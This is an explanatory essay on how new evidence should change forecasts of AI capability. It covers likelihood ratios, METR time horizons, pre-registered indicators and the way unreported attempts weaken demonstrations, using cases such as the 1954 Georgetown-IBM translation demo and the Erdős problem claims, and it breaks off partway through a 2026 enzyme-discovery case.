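# What evidence should change a forecast of AI capability

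## What a capability forecast is and how evidence changes it

A capability forecast is a probability that AI systems will be able to do a stated thing by a stated date. For example, a forecaster might give a 20% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to prepare small companies' annual accounts reliably from their raw records. (This figure and all others in the accounts example below are invented.) Governments, investors and AI companies act on such forecasts, and forecasters disagree widely. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point to two prominent pieces from 2025, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, which describe starkly different futures based on much the same public record.

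New results arrive every week, and a forecaster has to decide how much each one should change the forecast probability. The change can be calculated with Bayes' rule, which is a one-line formula. Most of the difficulty is in saying exactly what the forecast covers and judging how likely the result would have been if the forecast were going to turn out wrong.

### The ability, the conditions and the date

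The system in such a forecast is usually an agent, an AI system that uses tools to work towards a goal over many steps, such as opening files, running code and correcting its own errors. An agent combines a model with a harness. The model is the trained program, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude. The harness is the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions during a test or in use. Testers often compare systems on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

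The harness can matter as much as the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark of computer-security tasks on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws in one common class of software flaw. Another project then put the same model in a new harness, where it exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. So the claim "GPT-4 Turbo can exploit these flaws" is not definitely true or false unless it specifies the harness and the number of attempts.

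The accounts example hides the same trouble. Once the conditions go in, it splits into at least these forecasts:

- An agent can do it once: in some attempt, with any amount of help and money, it produces accounts that pass an audit.
- An agent can do it dependably: it passes on the first attempt for at least 98 of 100 companies drawn at random.
- An agent can do it dependably, with no human stepping in, for less than a bookkeeper charges.

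Each line requires everything in the line above it and more, so the probabilities can only fall from one line to the next. A forecaster could consistently hold 95%, 20% and 8%. One genuine success settles the "once" forecast but may barely change the other two. The 98% requirement is reasonable. METR (2026), a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates that high, because errors are costly or hard to spot.

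### The time horizon

Forecasters also want a measure they can follow over years, across models of very different strength. Many use METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

To get the number, METR first pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. Nguyen and Fithian count 228 tasks in the suite behind the 2026 figures, with typically about four human attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid human time and used an expert's value instead. METR then runs each agent on each task several times, and a program marks every run as a pass or a fail. Last comes a curve for the agent's chance *p* of success on a task that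 takes a person time *t*:

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here α reflects how strong the agent is, and β reflects how fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is *t* = 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is positive, so the horizon is shorter.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes on this measure. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was estimated at about 12 hours, but METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence for setting an upper bound. METR updated the measure in November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth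 of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, puts the horizon of recent models at about a working week and says it is doubling every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025.

These hours measure the difficulty of a task. Agents usually finish much faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon does not mean two hours of unattended work. Success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the GPT-5 agent has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The hours also apply mainly to software work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for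 computer use that depends on seeing the screen. Finally, some tenfold increases in the horizon are harder to achieve than others. Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI systems, which makes the step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A trend line in these numbers becomes a forecast once the forecaster adds how likely the trend is to continue. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's line to a working month of 167 hours and a working year of 2,000, and labels the resulting dates as what follows if the trend continues. The dates also depend heavily on which trend is used. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes about two doublings, which is a little over seven months at the recent pace and fourteen at the older one. METR notes that in the AI Futures Project's timelines model, a single parameter for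 how the difficulty of successive doublings changes can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, rejects the measure entirely as a guide to such questions. He objects that the tasks are contrived (a program can score them, nobody else is involved, and mistakes have minor consequences) and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. Data from inside AI companies give some support to his first objection. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the real research tasks agents complete with 80% success are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted the OpenAI figure upward. Projections from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

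Part of that gap comes from which people METR times. They are skilled but new to the job, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. Dividing the projections by ten would still leave them three or four times too long. That seems a fair reason to keep the time horizon as evidence about software tasks with checkable answers rather than discard it. But a forecaster making a prediction about real accounts or real research has to specify that in the forecast's conditions, and then give a METR figure less weight.

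### Odds and the likelihood ratio

Suppose the forecast is now well stated and a result comes in. The sum is easiest in odds, the probability that the forecast is true set against the probability that it is false. A forecast of 20% is 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Then:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Odds of a to b convert back to a probability of a/(a + b).

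*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the example of a medical test. Before the test, the odds that a patient is sick are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so the likelihood ratio is 90/30 = 3. A positive result therefore changes the odds from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, which is a 3/7, or 43%, chance of sickness.

The same calculation works for the accounts forecast as for the sickness. The hypothesis is that agents will do the work dependably by the end of 2028, and a forecaster gives it a 20% chance. During 2027, an independent tester picks 50 companies at random, and an agent gets 45 sets of accounts right. If the forecaster thought that result was 90% likely if the hypothesis is true and 30% likely if it is false, the forecast should rise to 43%. If the news is instead a developer's video of an agent finishing one company's accounts,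 the forecast should change much less. The forecaster thought such a video was 99% likely if the hypothesis is true and 90% likely if it is false, because somebody would manage it once in either case. The ratio is 1.1, so the odds go from 1 to 4 up to 1.1 to 4, and the forecast rises to just under 22%.

The same ratio moves different forecasts by different amounts:

| Forecast before | After a ratio of 1.1 | After a ratio of 3 | After a ratio of 10 |
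|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5% | 14% | 34% |
| 20% | 22% | 43% | 71% |
| 50% | 52% | 75% | 91% |

An unlikely outcome can remain unlikely even after strong evidence for it. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a condition that affects one person in 15,000 and a physical sign that is ten times as common in people with the condition as in people without it. Finding the sign raises the chance that a person has the condition to only about one in 1,500.

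The video in the example may be astonishing to watch, but it changes the forecast little because the forecaster expected it under both hypotheses. Bayes' rule also gives the new probability as the old one times P(evidence if true), divided by P(evidence) overall. Since P(evidence if true) cannot exceed 1, the new probability cannot exceed the old one divided by the probability the forecaster gave to seeing the evidence. For example, a forecaster at 20% who was 90% sure of seeing a result cannot go above 22.2% on seeing it.

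Forecasters who share the rule can therefore react very differently to the same news. In November 2026 METR published a study of Anthropic based on internal company data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report persuaded many people to expect faster progress, but that he made only minor changes because he had already expected roughly this result. He added that anyone who made a major update must have made a mistake earlier. That claim is too strong, because a forecaster who had good grounds for giving the finding a 30% chance should still update when it appears, and events with a 30% chance happen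 three times in ten even when the forecaster has made no mistake.

When an expected result fails to appear, the forecast can move much more. If the video never came, the ratio would be 1% to 10%, or 0.1, and the forecast would drop from 20% to about 2.4%. Greenblatt (2025) gives a real case in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August. No jump of that size came, and he revised his timelines. Some absences are weaker evidence. Barnett and Thiergart stress that a success proves a system can do at least that much, while a failure may only mean that the testers had a poor harness. If the test would have failed whether or not the system had the capability, the ratio is close to 1.

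The rule does not supply the two probabilities, so the forecaster has to judge them. "The forecast is false" covers many different futures, from one where agents never learn to read a ledger to one where they master the work in 2029, so where one careful forecaster estimates a ratio of 3, another might reach 2 or 5. Writing both numbers down still helps, because the forecaster then has to estimate how likely the result was if the forecast is false, a step people tend to skip.

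### Questions to settle before giving a large ratio

That skipped number is the bottom half of the ratio, so the ratio can be large only when that number is small. Several things can make the number large. If the developer selected the success from many attempts, it would probably have had a success to show in either case. A result that nobody can reproduce may be due to chance. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that when METR set agents to speed up the training of a small language model, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but careful checking showed that the gains were noise.

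It also matters whether the system is dependable. On ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday office and household tasks, the best model succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*. An ability also may not carry over to other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, although the same update showed coding horizons still growing. Human help and cost matter too. Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up its research mainly by assisting people, with fully autonomous contributions still secondary. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day at list prices in October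 2026.

How much cost, dependability and human help matter depends on the forecast. For "an agent can do it once", a single success that others can verify is enough, regardless of cost or dependability. For "an agent can do it dependably, without help, for less than a bookkeeper charges", a result that leaves any of those conditions untested could have occurred just as easily if the forecast were false, so its likelihood ratio should stay near 1.

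## Choosing in advance the evidence that would change the forecast

Before a result exists, a forecaster can judge most honestly how likely it would be if the forecast were false. Afterwards, a forecaster who doubted that an agent would pass a test can decide that the test was too easy, and one who expected success can blame a poor harness for a failure. Either might be right, but by then it is hard to tell a fair judgement from an excuse. Readers can check a claim like Zvi's, that he had already expected METR's finding about Anthropic, only if he wrote down a probability beforehand.

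The remedy is to list indicators in advance. An indicator is an event that will either happen or not by a stated date, and that would change the forecast. For each one, the forecaster writes down the chance that it happens and what the forecast would be in either case.

### How far an indicator should move the forecast

These numbers constrain one another. Today's forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts that could follow, weighted by how likely each is:

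forecast now = P(happens) × forecast if it happens + P(does not happen) × forecast if it does not

Suppose, returning to the 20% accounts forecast and using invented numbers throughout, that an indicator has an even chance of happening. The forecaster would raise the forecast to 30% if it happened and lower it to 10% if it did not. These average to 20%, so the numbers are consistent. If the forecaster would instead stay at 20% when the indicator did not happen, the average would be 25%. Either the forecast should already be 25%, or the indicator's absence should lower it.

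Working through an indicator can therefore change a forecast before any result arrives. In an example from *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025), an expert starts at about 10%, considers what would follow if one related event did or did not happen, and ends up at 13%. The second number is probably better, because the first was a quick guess.

A forecaster can use the same numbers to decide which indicators are worth waiting for. The even-chance indicator moves the forecast by 10 points whichever way it turns out, so its expected move is 10 points. An event with a 2% chance of happening might lift the forecast from 20% to 90%, but if it does not happen, the forecast falls only to 18.6%. Its expected move is 2% of 70 points plus 98% of 1.4 points, or about 3 points. Although the unlikely event has a likelihood ratio of 36 and the even-chance indicator has a ratio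 of only 1.7, the forecaster should expect to learn more from the even-chance indicator. The unlikely event would be a poor test to pay for, but it is still worth writing down so that the forecaster has a response ready if it happens.

### Conditional trees and the value of information

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find good indicators systematically. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Twenty-one were experts on AI or existential risk, and three were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records on short-term questions. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, named events at least 10% likely that would change the estimate a lot, and said how much each would change it. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with a branch for each outcome and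 a revised estimate at the end of each branch.

The researchers turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and then about 20 minutes on each of a shorter list. The researchers scored the questions by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to a question to change a forecast, before knowing the answer. With *U* for the final outcome and *c* for the indicator, the formula in their Appendix 4 amounts to:

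VOI = P(*c*) × KL( P(*U* | *c*) ‖ P(*U*) ) + P(not *c*) × KL( P(*U* | not *c*) ‖ P(*U*) )

P(*U* | *c*) is the forecast if the indicator happens. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability is from another:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = *p* log( *p* / *q* ) + (1 − *p*) log( (1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*) )

A question's score is zero if its answer does not move the forecast, and one large move counts for much more than several small ones with the same total. A question gets the highest possible score if its answer would settle *U* completely. McCaslin and colleagues divide each score by that maximum, which gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty about *U* that the answer should remove on average.

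*CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark for the quality of indicators that language models propose, distinguishes this kind of measure from "impact", the plain change in belief. The two can give quite different pictures of the invented indicators above:

| Chance it happens | Forecast if it does | Forecast if it does not | Expected move | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 10% | 10 points | 6.5% |
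| 2% | 90% | 18.6% | 2.8 points | 4.7% |

The even-chance indicator scores higher on both measures, but by much less on the second, because that measure gives extra weight to the small chance of getting close to certainty.

McCaslin and colleagues then compared their questions with popular AI questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative (p = .025, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 40). Among questions with later dates, theirs were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

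The interview questions for 2030 were about nine times as informative as the platform questions, but they removed only about 1.2% of the forecasters' uncertainty on average. The top question, about AI systems shutting many people out of voting, banking or free movement, scored 3.55%, mainly because of a single respondent. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Without that question, the published averages still put the other interview questions at roughly seven times the platform questions, so the result does not depend on that one answer. The comparison also somewhat favored the interview questions, because most of them had passed a screening round, while the platform questions were chosen for their popularity. The scores are based on how forecasters think they will change their minds, so the researchers suggest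 surveying them again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they do.

In the interviews, people tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events rather than duller, more likely ones, and the interviewers regretted not asking how probable each event was. Asking for that probability first would catch many events like the 2% one in the table.

Anyone can apply the method to a capability forecast, but they would have to rank the questions again, because the original ranking was for extinction risk. One question was whether AI would be buying more than $1 million of goods and services a year on its own by 2030. The superforecasters gave it 0.02% of the maximum score, but it might be the best question on the list for forecasting whether agents can handle purchasing. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute similarly found that progress in many AI capabilities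 would do little to change people's estimates of existential risk. The same progress could still be excellent evidence about what AI will be able to do next.

Later work has applied parts of the approach to questions closer to AI capability. For LEAP, its regular expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to list AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, then turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next survey (*Introducing LEAP*). The panel also forecasts dated benchmark results. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best system to score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that benchmark performance outpaced most of the panel's near-term forecasts. These dated questions are useful, but a forecaster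 still has to work out how much each answer would change a particular forecast.

### Newman's indicators and the record so far

Indicators can also come from comparing two possible futures. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (early 2025), Steve Newman described the slowest and fastest paths to AGI he could argue for and looked for visible differences between them. By AGI he meant AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. In the slow scenario, AI gets better at self-contained tasks with clear answers, agents mostly disappoint, and by 2035 the world has not changed drastically. In the fast scenario, progress spreads to messy work and AI drives more and more of AI research. Even in this scenario, he found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028.

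These were his public signs of the fast scenario:

- Reasoning models (trained to work through a problem before answering) take another major step, and the gains reach beyond maths, science and code.
- AI handles work that means searching through a company's own files, such as drafting a marketing campaign.
- AI makes fewer silly mistakes and becomes harder to trick.
- People widely adopt agents that work in open settings such as the internet.
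- Users give AI longer and longer tasks.
- Adoption spreads beyond enthusiasts.
- A larger model brings a broad advance, preferably before the end of 2025.
- Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically.
- At least one breakthrough a year matches the arrival of reasoning models.

On the fast path, Newman expected major progress on many of these in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026.

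Spending is the easiest to check. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion. Newman's slow scenario allowed for a temporary pullback, so the increase is some evidence for the fast scenario, although it is more direct evidence of what the companies believe than of what their systems can do.

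The gains in mathematics are even more striking. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, where the best score in July 2025 had been about 5%. But Newman's slow scenario also included ever more impressive results on FrontierMath, because its problems have definite answers. The speed of the gains may be some evidence, but success on FrontierMath does not distinguish his scenarios well. Progress on work without clear answers would distinguish them better, and the record there is weaker. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful.

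The indicator about agents is hard to score because Newman did not say how much adoption would count as "widespread". McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether these results meet the indicator.

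He thought the most important question was how much AI speeds up AI research, and he doubted that outsiders would be able to see it. In his slow scenario, AI doubles the speed of researchers' work. This resembles METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but the two quantities are different, since researchers could work twice as fast without their models improving twice as fast. Without an agreed measure, people could use METR's estimate to support either scenario.

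Several of these indicators would also tend to occur together, so a forecaster should not treat each as independent evidence. McCaslin and colleagues asked the superforecasters about four warning signs, singly in one survey and in combination in another. Individual signs multiplied the estimated risk of extinction by between 1.9 and 23 on average, but all four together multiplied it by only about 11. The two surveys averaged the answers differently, which probably explains part of the gap. Still, multiplying the separate effects would have given a factor of more than 1,000.

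### What Cotra and Narayanan would count against their own views

Writing down evidence that would count against one's own view is harder. Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan tried to do this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, published in *Asterisk* magazine in April 2025. Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, argued that the outside world limits the speed of AI progress. He thinks agents have to learn from failures on real tasks in real organisations, which takes time. Cotra, then a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, worried that AI companies could avoid most of that wait by training systems on games, simulations and their own internal work.

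Narayanan named several results that would count against his view:

- Skills learned in games carry over substantially to open-ended tasks, or developers build truly convincing simulations.
- A small team builds an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell.
- A general personal assistant works well out of the box in 2025 or 2026.
- Records from inside AI companies show staff letting AI systems lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money.

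He called the second "super convincing" because he did not expect high costs to last. It is a good indicator for his view because it tests whether reliability is possible regardless of price, and he and Cotra mostly agreed about price.

Cotra also thought the disagreement centred on how well training on easily collected data transfers to messy real work. She suggested that ten million practice runs on video games might cut the real-world examples needed to train an AI lawyer from ten million to 10,000. She did not say outright what would change her mind, but her example implies that it would count against her view if systems still needed millions of real examples for each new job after extensive training on games and simulations. However, as she pointed out, outsiders do not know what companies train their models on, so they cannot easily tell whether a system has transferred a skill or already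 practised the task.

Some evidence on Narayanan's last item has since appeared. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. That is a large change in the direction he described, but people still supervise the work, the figure comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it covers research rather than purchasing or money. It is unclear how much this should change his view, because neither speaker set a threshold for the item.

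Narayanan might not see that as a defect. In the same conversation, he objected that forecasters concentrate on "really, really narrow questions" with clear yes-or-no answers. He would rather derive several predictions from each worldview and have people judge which worldview fits events better. He is right that no single benchmark score can settle whether the world puts a speed limit on AI. But his method still needs individual predictions, and the judging works better if everyone knows beforehand who will judge and by what standard.

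### Writing an indicator that people can score

A usable indicator specifies the task, the success rate, the permitted help, the budget, the judge and the date. Take Newman's sign that AI is getting better at work that does not fit neatly into a chat session. A forecaster interested in company accounts could rewrite it like this, again with invented figures:

- **Task:** prepare annual accounts from the raw bank records, invoices and emails of 50 small companies, which the tester draws at random from a public register after the developer has released the agent.
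- **Success rate:** at least 45 of the 50 sets are correct on the first attempt.
- **Permitted help:** the agent may send each company's owner up to five written questions. Nobody corrects or restarts it.
- **Budget:** no more than $200 per company, including all computing costs.
- **Judge:** two auditors with no ties to the developer check every set, and a third decides if they disagree.
- **Date:** the tester publishes the result by 31 December 2027. If nobody runs the test, the indicator is void.

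The last condition prevents a test that was never run from being counted as a failed one. The random draw matters because some measures get harder as AI improves. Cotra gives the example of another milestone Newman has proposed, the share of live software issues on the code-hosting site GitHub that AI solves instead of people. Once AI can solve one type of issue, programmers use it for all issues of that type, so the issues left for people are the ones it cannot solve. A random sample of companies does not get harder in this way.

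With the 90% and 30% from the earlier accounts example, the overall chance of a pass is 42%. A pass would again raise the forecast from 20% to 43%, and a failure would cut it to about 3%. On average, the forecast would move 19 points, and the test should remove about a quarter of the forecaster's uncertainty.

Those figures depend on where the forecaster sets the passing threshold. Whether or not the forecast was true, the agent would probably pass if 20 correct sets were enough and fail if the test required all 50. McCaslin and colleagues adjusted the thresholds in their questions for this reason, and asked their question writers to imagine false positives and false negatives. For the accounts test, a false positive might be a sample with unusually tidy records, and a false negative might be a good agent that could not open one bank's files. The forecaster should add rules for such cases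 before the tester draws the sample.

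## Judging a single demonstration

Most AI news comes from demonstrations, not from tests specified in advance. A demonstration, like the developer's video in the accounts example, is a published success on one or a few tasks, without a full count of attempts. The developer usually also doesn't disclose why it picked the task, how much it prepared the system, or how much of the work people did. Repeated attempts or any of these other factors can make a success likely even for a system that lacks the ability.

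### How unreported attempts weaken a success

Suppose a capable system succeeds at some kind of task 30% of the time and an incapable one 1% of the time. (All figures here are invented.) The developer announces a single attempt beforehand, and it succeeds. The likelihood ratio is 30/1 = 30, which raises the probability that the system is capable from 20% to 88%.

Now suppose that the developer makes 200 attempts in private and publishes a success if it gets one. For a success rate *p* and *n* attempts:

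P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The capable system is practically certain to succeed at least once in 200 attempts, but the incapable one also has an 87% chance of doing so (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The ratio of the two probabilities is now about 1.15.

| Attempts made | At least one success if capable | At least one success if incapable | Likelihood ratio | A 20% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
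| 1 | 30% | 1% | 30 | 88% |
| 10 | 97% | 9.6% | 10 | 72% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 39% | 2.5 | 39% |
| 200 | almost 100% | 87% | 1.15 | 22% |

The published video could look the same in every row, and the forecaster often does not know which row applies. This uncertainty makes the video much weaker evidence of capability. If one attempt and 200 attempts seem equally likely, the chance of seeing a success is the average of the two rows, which is 65% for a capable system and 44% for an incapable one. A success is then only about 1.5 times as likely from a capable system as from an incapable one.

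A full count is much more informative. For *k* successes in *n* attempts, the ratio is:

(0.30/0.01)ᵏ × (0.70/0.99)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a capable system succeeds on 30% of attempts and a less capable one on 1%. Three successes in ten attempts are then about 2,400 times as likely from the capable system. One success in ten is only 1.3 times as likely, and one in 200 would be overwhelming evidence that the system is not the capable one.

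This arithmetic assumes that every attempt is independent and every task is equally hard. In practice, a system may always solve some problems and never solve others, so a developer can get a success by choosing the right problem as easily as by making many attempts. The 200 attempts can also come from 200 teams that each try once. If only the successful team posts its result, it can truthfully say that it tried once.

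Preparation and human help directly raise the incapable system's 1% success rate. If an expert's hints raise that rate to 10%, and the capable system's from 30% to 50%, the ratio of the two rates for a single announced attempt drops from 30 to 5.

### The translation demonstration of 1954

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into the machine, which almost immediately printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". The *New York Times* put the story on its front page.

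*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes the program as having six rules and a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings. Each dictionary entry had at most two English equivalents, with codes for choosing between them. For example, the stem *ugl-* could become "angle" or "coal", and the program chose by checking the ending that came next. Other rules reversed the order of neighbouring words or left a word out. The program did no broader analysis of grammar, and it had no categories for nouns or verbs and no representation of a clause.

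The demonstration used just over 60 sentences. Most were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They produce alcohol out of potatoes" and "Starch is produced out of potatoes". There were no questions, negatives or compound sentences, and nearly every verb was in the third person. About 20 sentences on other subjects were more varied, and the journalists liked these best. Hutchins concludes that the team had designed dictionary entries and codes specifically for those sentences.

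Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that in "five, perhaps three, years" machines might be translating in important fields of several languages. One newspaper reported an estimate that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, though nobody knows whether Dostert said so. Georgetown got money for a full project in 1956 and assigned more than 20 researchers to it. They studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

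Ten years of disappointing results led the funders to set up a committee, ALPAC, which reported in 1966. It complained that later Georgetown translations needed heavy editing, while the 1954 ones had needed none. Hutchins considers this comparison invalid because the 1954 system was a showcase built around a small set of sentences. The demonstration had therefore misled people into thinking first that good machine translation was close, and later that work on ordinary text was a step backwards.

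Newspapers reported that the experiment was small, but readers also needed an estimate of how likely the same demonstration would have been if general translation were still decades away. It would have been almost certain, since the team could keep adjusting its entries until every sentence came out well, so the likelihood ratio for Dostert's forecast was close to 1. The demonstration was much better evidence for the modest claim that a computer could do any translation at all, because all earlier work on the subject had been theoretical.

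### The missing denominator in mathematics

Even in mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong, a demonstration can be hard to judge. A correct proof may already be known, or it may answer a different question from the one people cared about.

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). His website lists a problem as "open" when he does not know of a paper that solves it, and GPT-5 had found existing papers with solutions. The post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised.

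Weil's version left out a qualification in the original claim. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke had written that GPT-5 identified ten problems "listed as open". Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney later described the result in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) as locating previously published solutions. A system that searched very well but was hopeless at proving theorems could have done the same, so the episode should barely have changed a forecast about solving open problems. It was good evidence about literature search, which Bloom himself called "already useful and impressive enough".

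Google DeepMind soon provided a proper count. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a research agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia includes a checker, itself an AI model, that discards answers it thinks are wrong. Mathematicians then went through the rest:

| Stage | Number remaining | Share of the 700 |
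|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Aletheia's checker thinks the answer may be correct | 212 | 30% |
| Mathematicians can definitely mark it right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| The answer is technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| It answers the question Erdős intended | 13 | 1.9% |
| It appears to be new | 5 | 0.7% |

The drop from 63 to 13 came from problem statements that were flawed or that Aletheia had misread, often in a way that made them trivial. Eight of the 13 remaining answers were to problems already solved in the literature. Aletheia had found five of those solutions there and rediscovered the other three. Three of the five new results solved only part of a problem. The team's experts judged that none of the five deserved its own research paper and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students.

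The team had at one point counted nine new solutions. It removed four from the count after checking the literature and the intended meaning of the problems, which took longer than any other stage. If Google DeepMind had announced all nine straight away, readers would have had no way to know that four should not have been counted.

Even with the table, the success rate is uncertain. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that 13 out of 700 is not a rate of successful proofs, because the 13 include papers that Aletheia merely found and the 700 include problems that people had already solved. Mathematicians did not examine the 488 answers that the checker rejected, and some of those may have been right. But Feng and colleagues describe their classification as an upper bound on novelty, since somebody may yet find older solutions.

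Other AI results had also turned out to have earlier solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, working with a system called Aristotle, also solved problem #397, one of the three that Aletheia had rediscovered. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the problem had appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao called the model's solution to #281 "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. Feng and colleagues list #281 among the problems that already had a solution in the literature, although Tao thought the model's proof was rather different from earlier ones.

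Tao (2026) described the underlying bias in a January post. People who try an AI tool on an open problem and get nowhere have little reason to report it, and few others share the news when they do. He praised Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven for starting a database that also records failures. From that database, he estimated the true success rate on Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two", with most successes on the easier problems. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports another selection effect he pointed out. It is easy to run AI systems unattended on hundreds of obscure problems, so the solutions they find alone tend to be simple.

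Besides failures, the missing information includes the amount of human help, the computing used and the overlap with earlier literature, according to Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". They mention another count that includes both successes and attempts, in which a proof-searching agent tried 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine.

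### The enzyme system and the Bun port

The judgment of a demonstration depends heavily on what people disclose about the human share of the work, as a case from 2026 shows. In September, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). The New York Times then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

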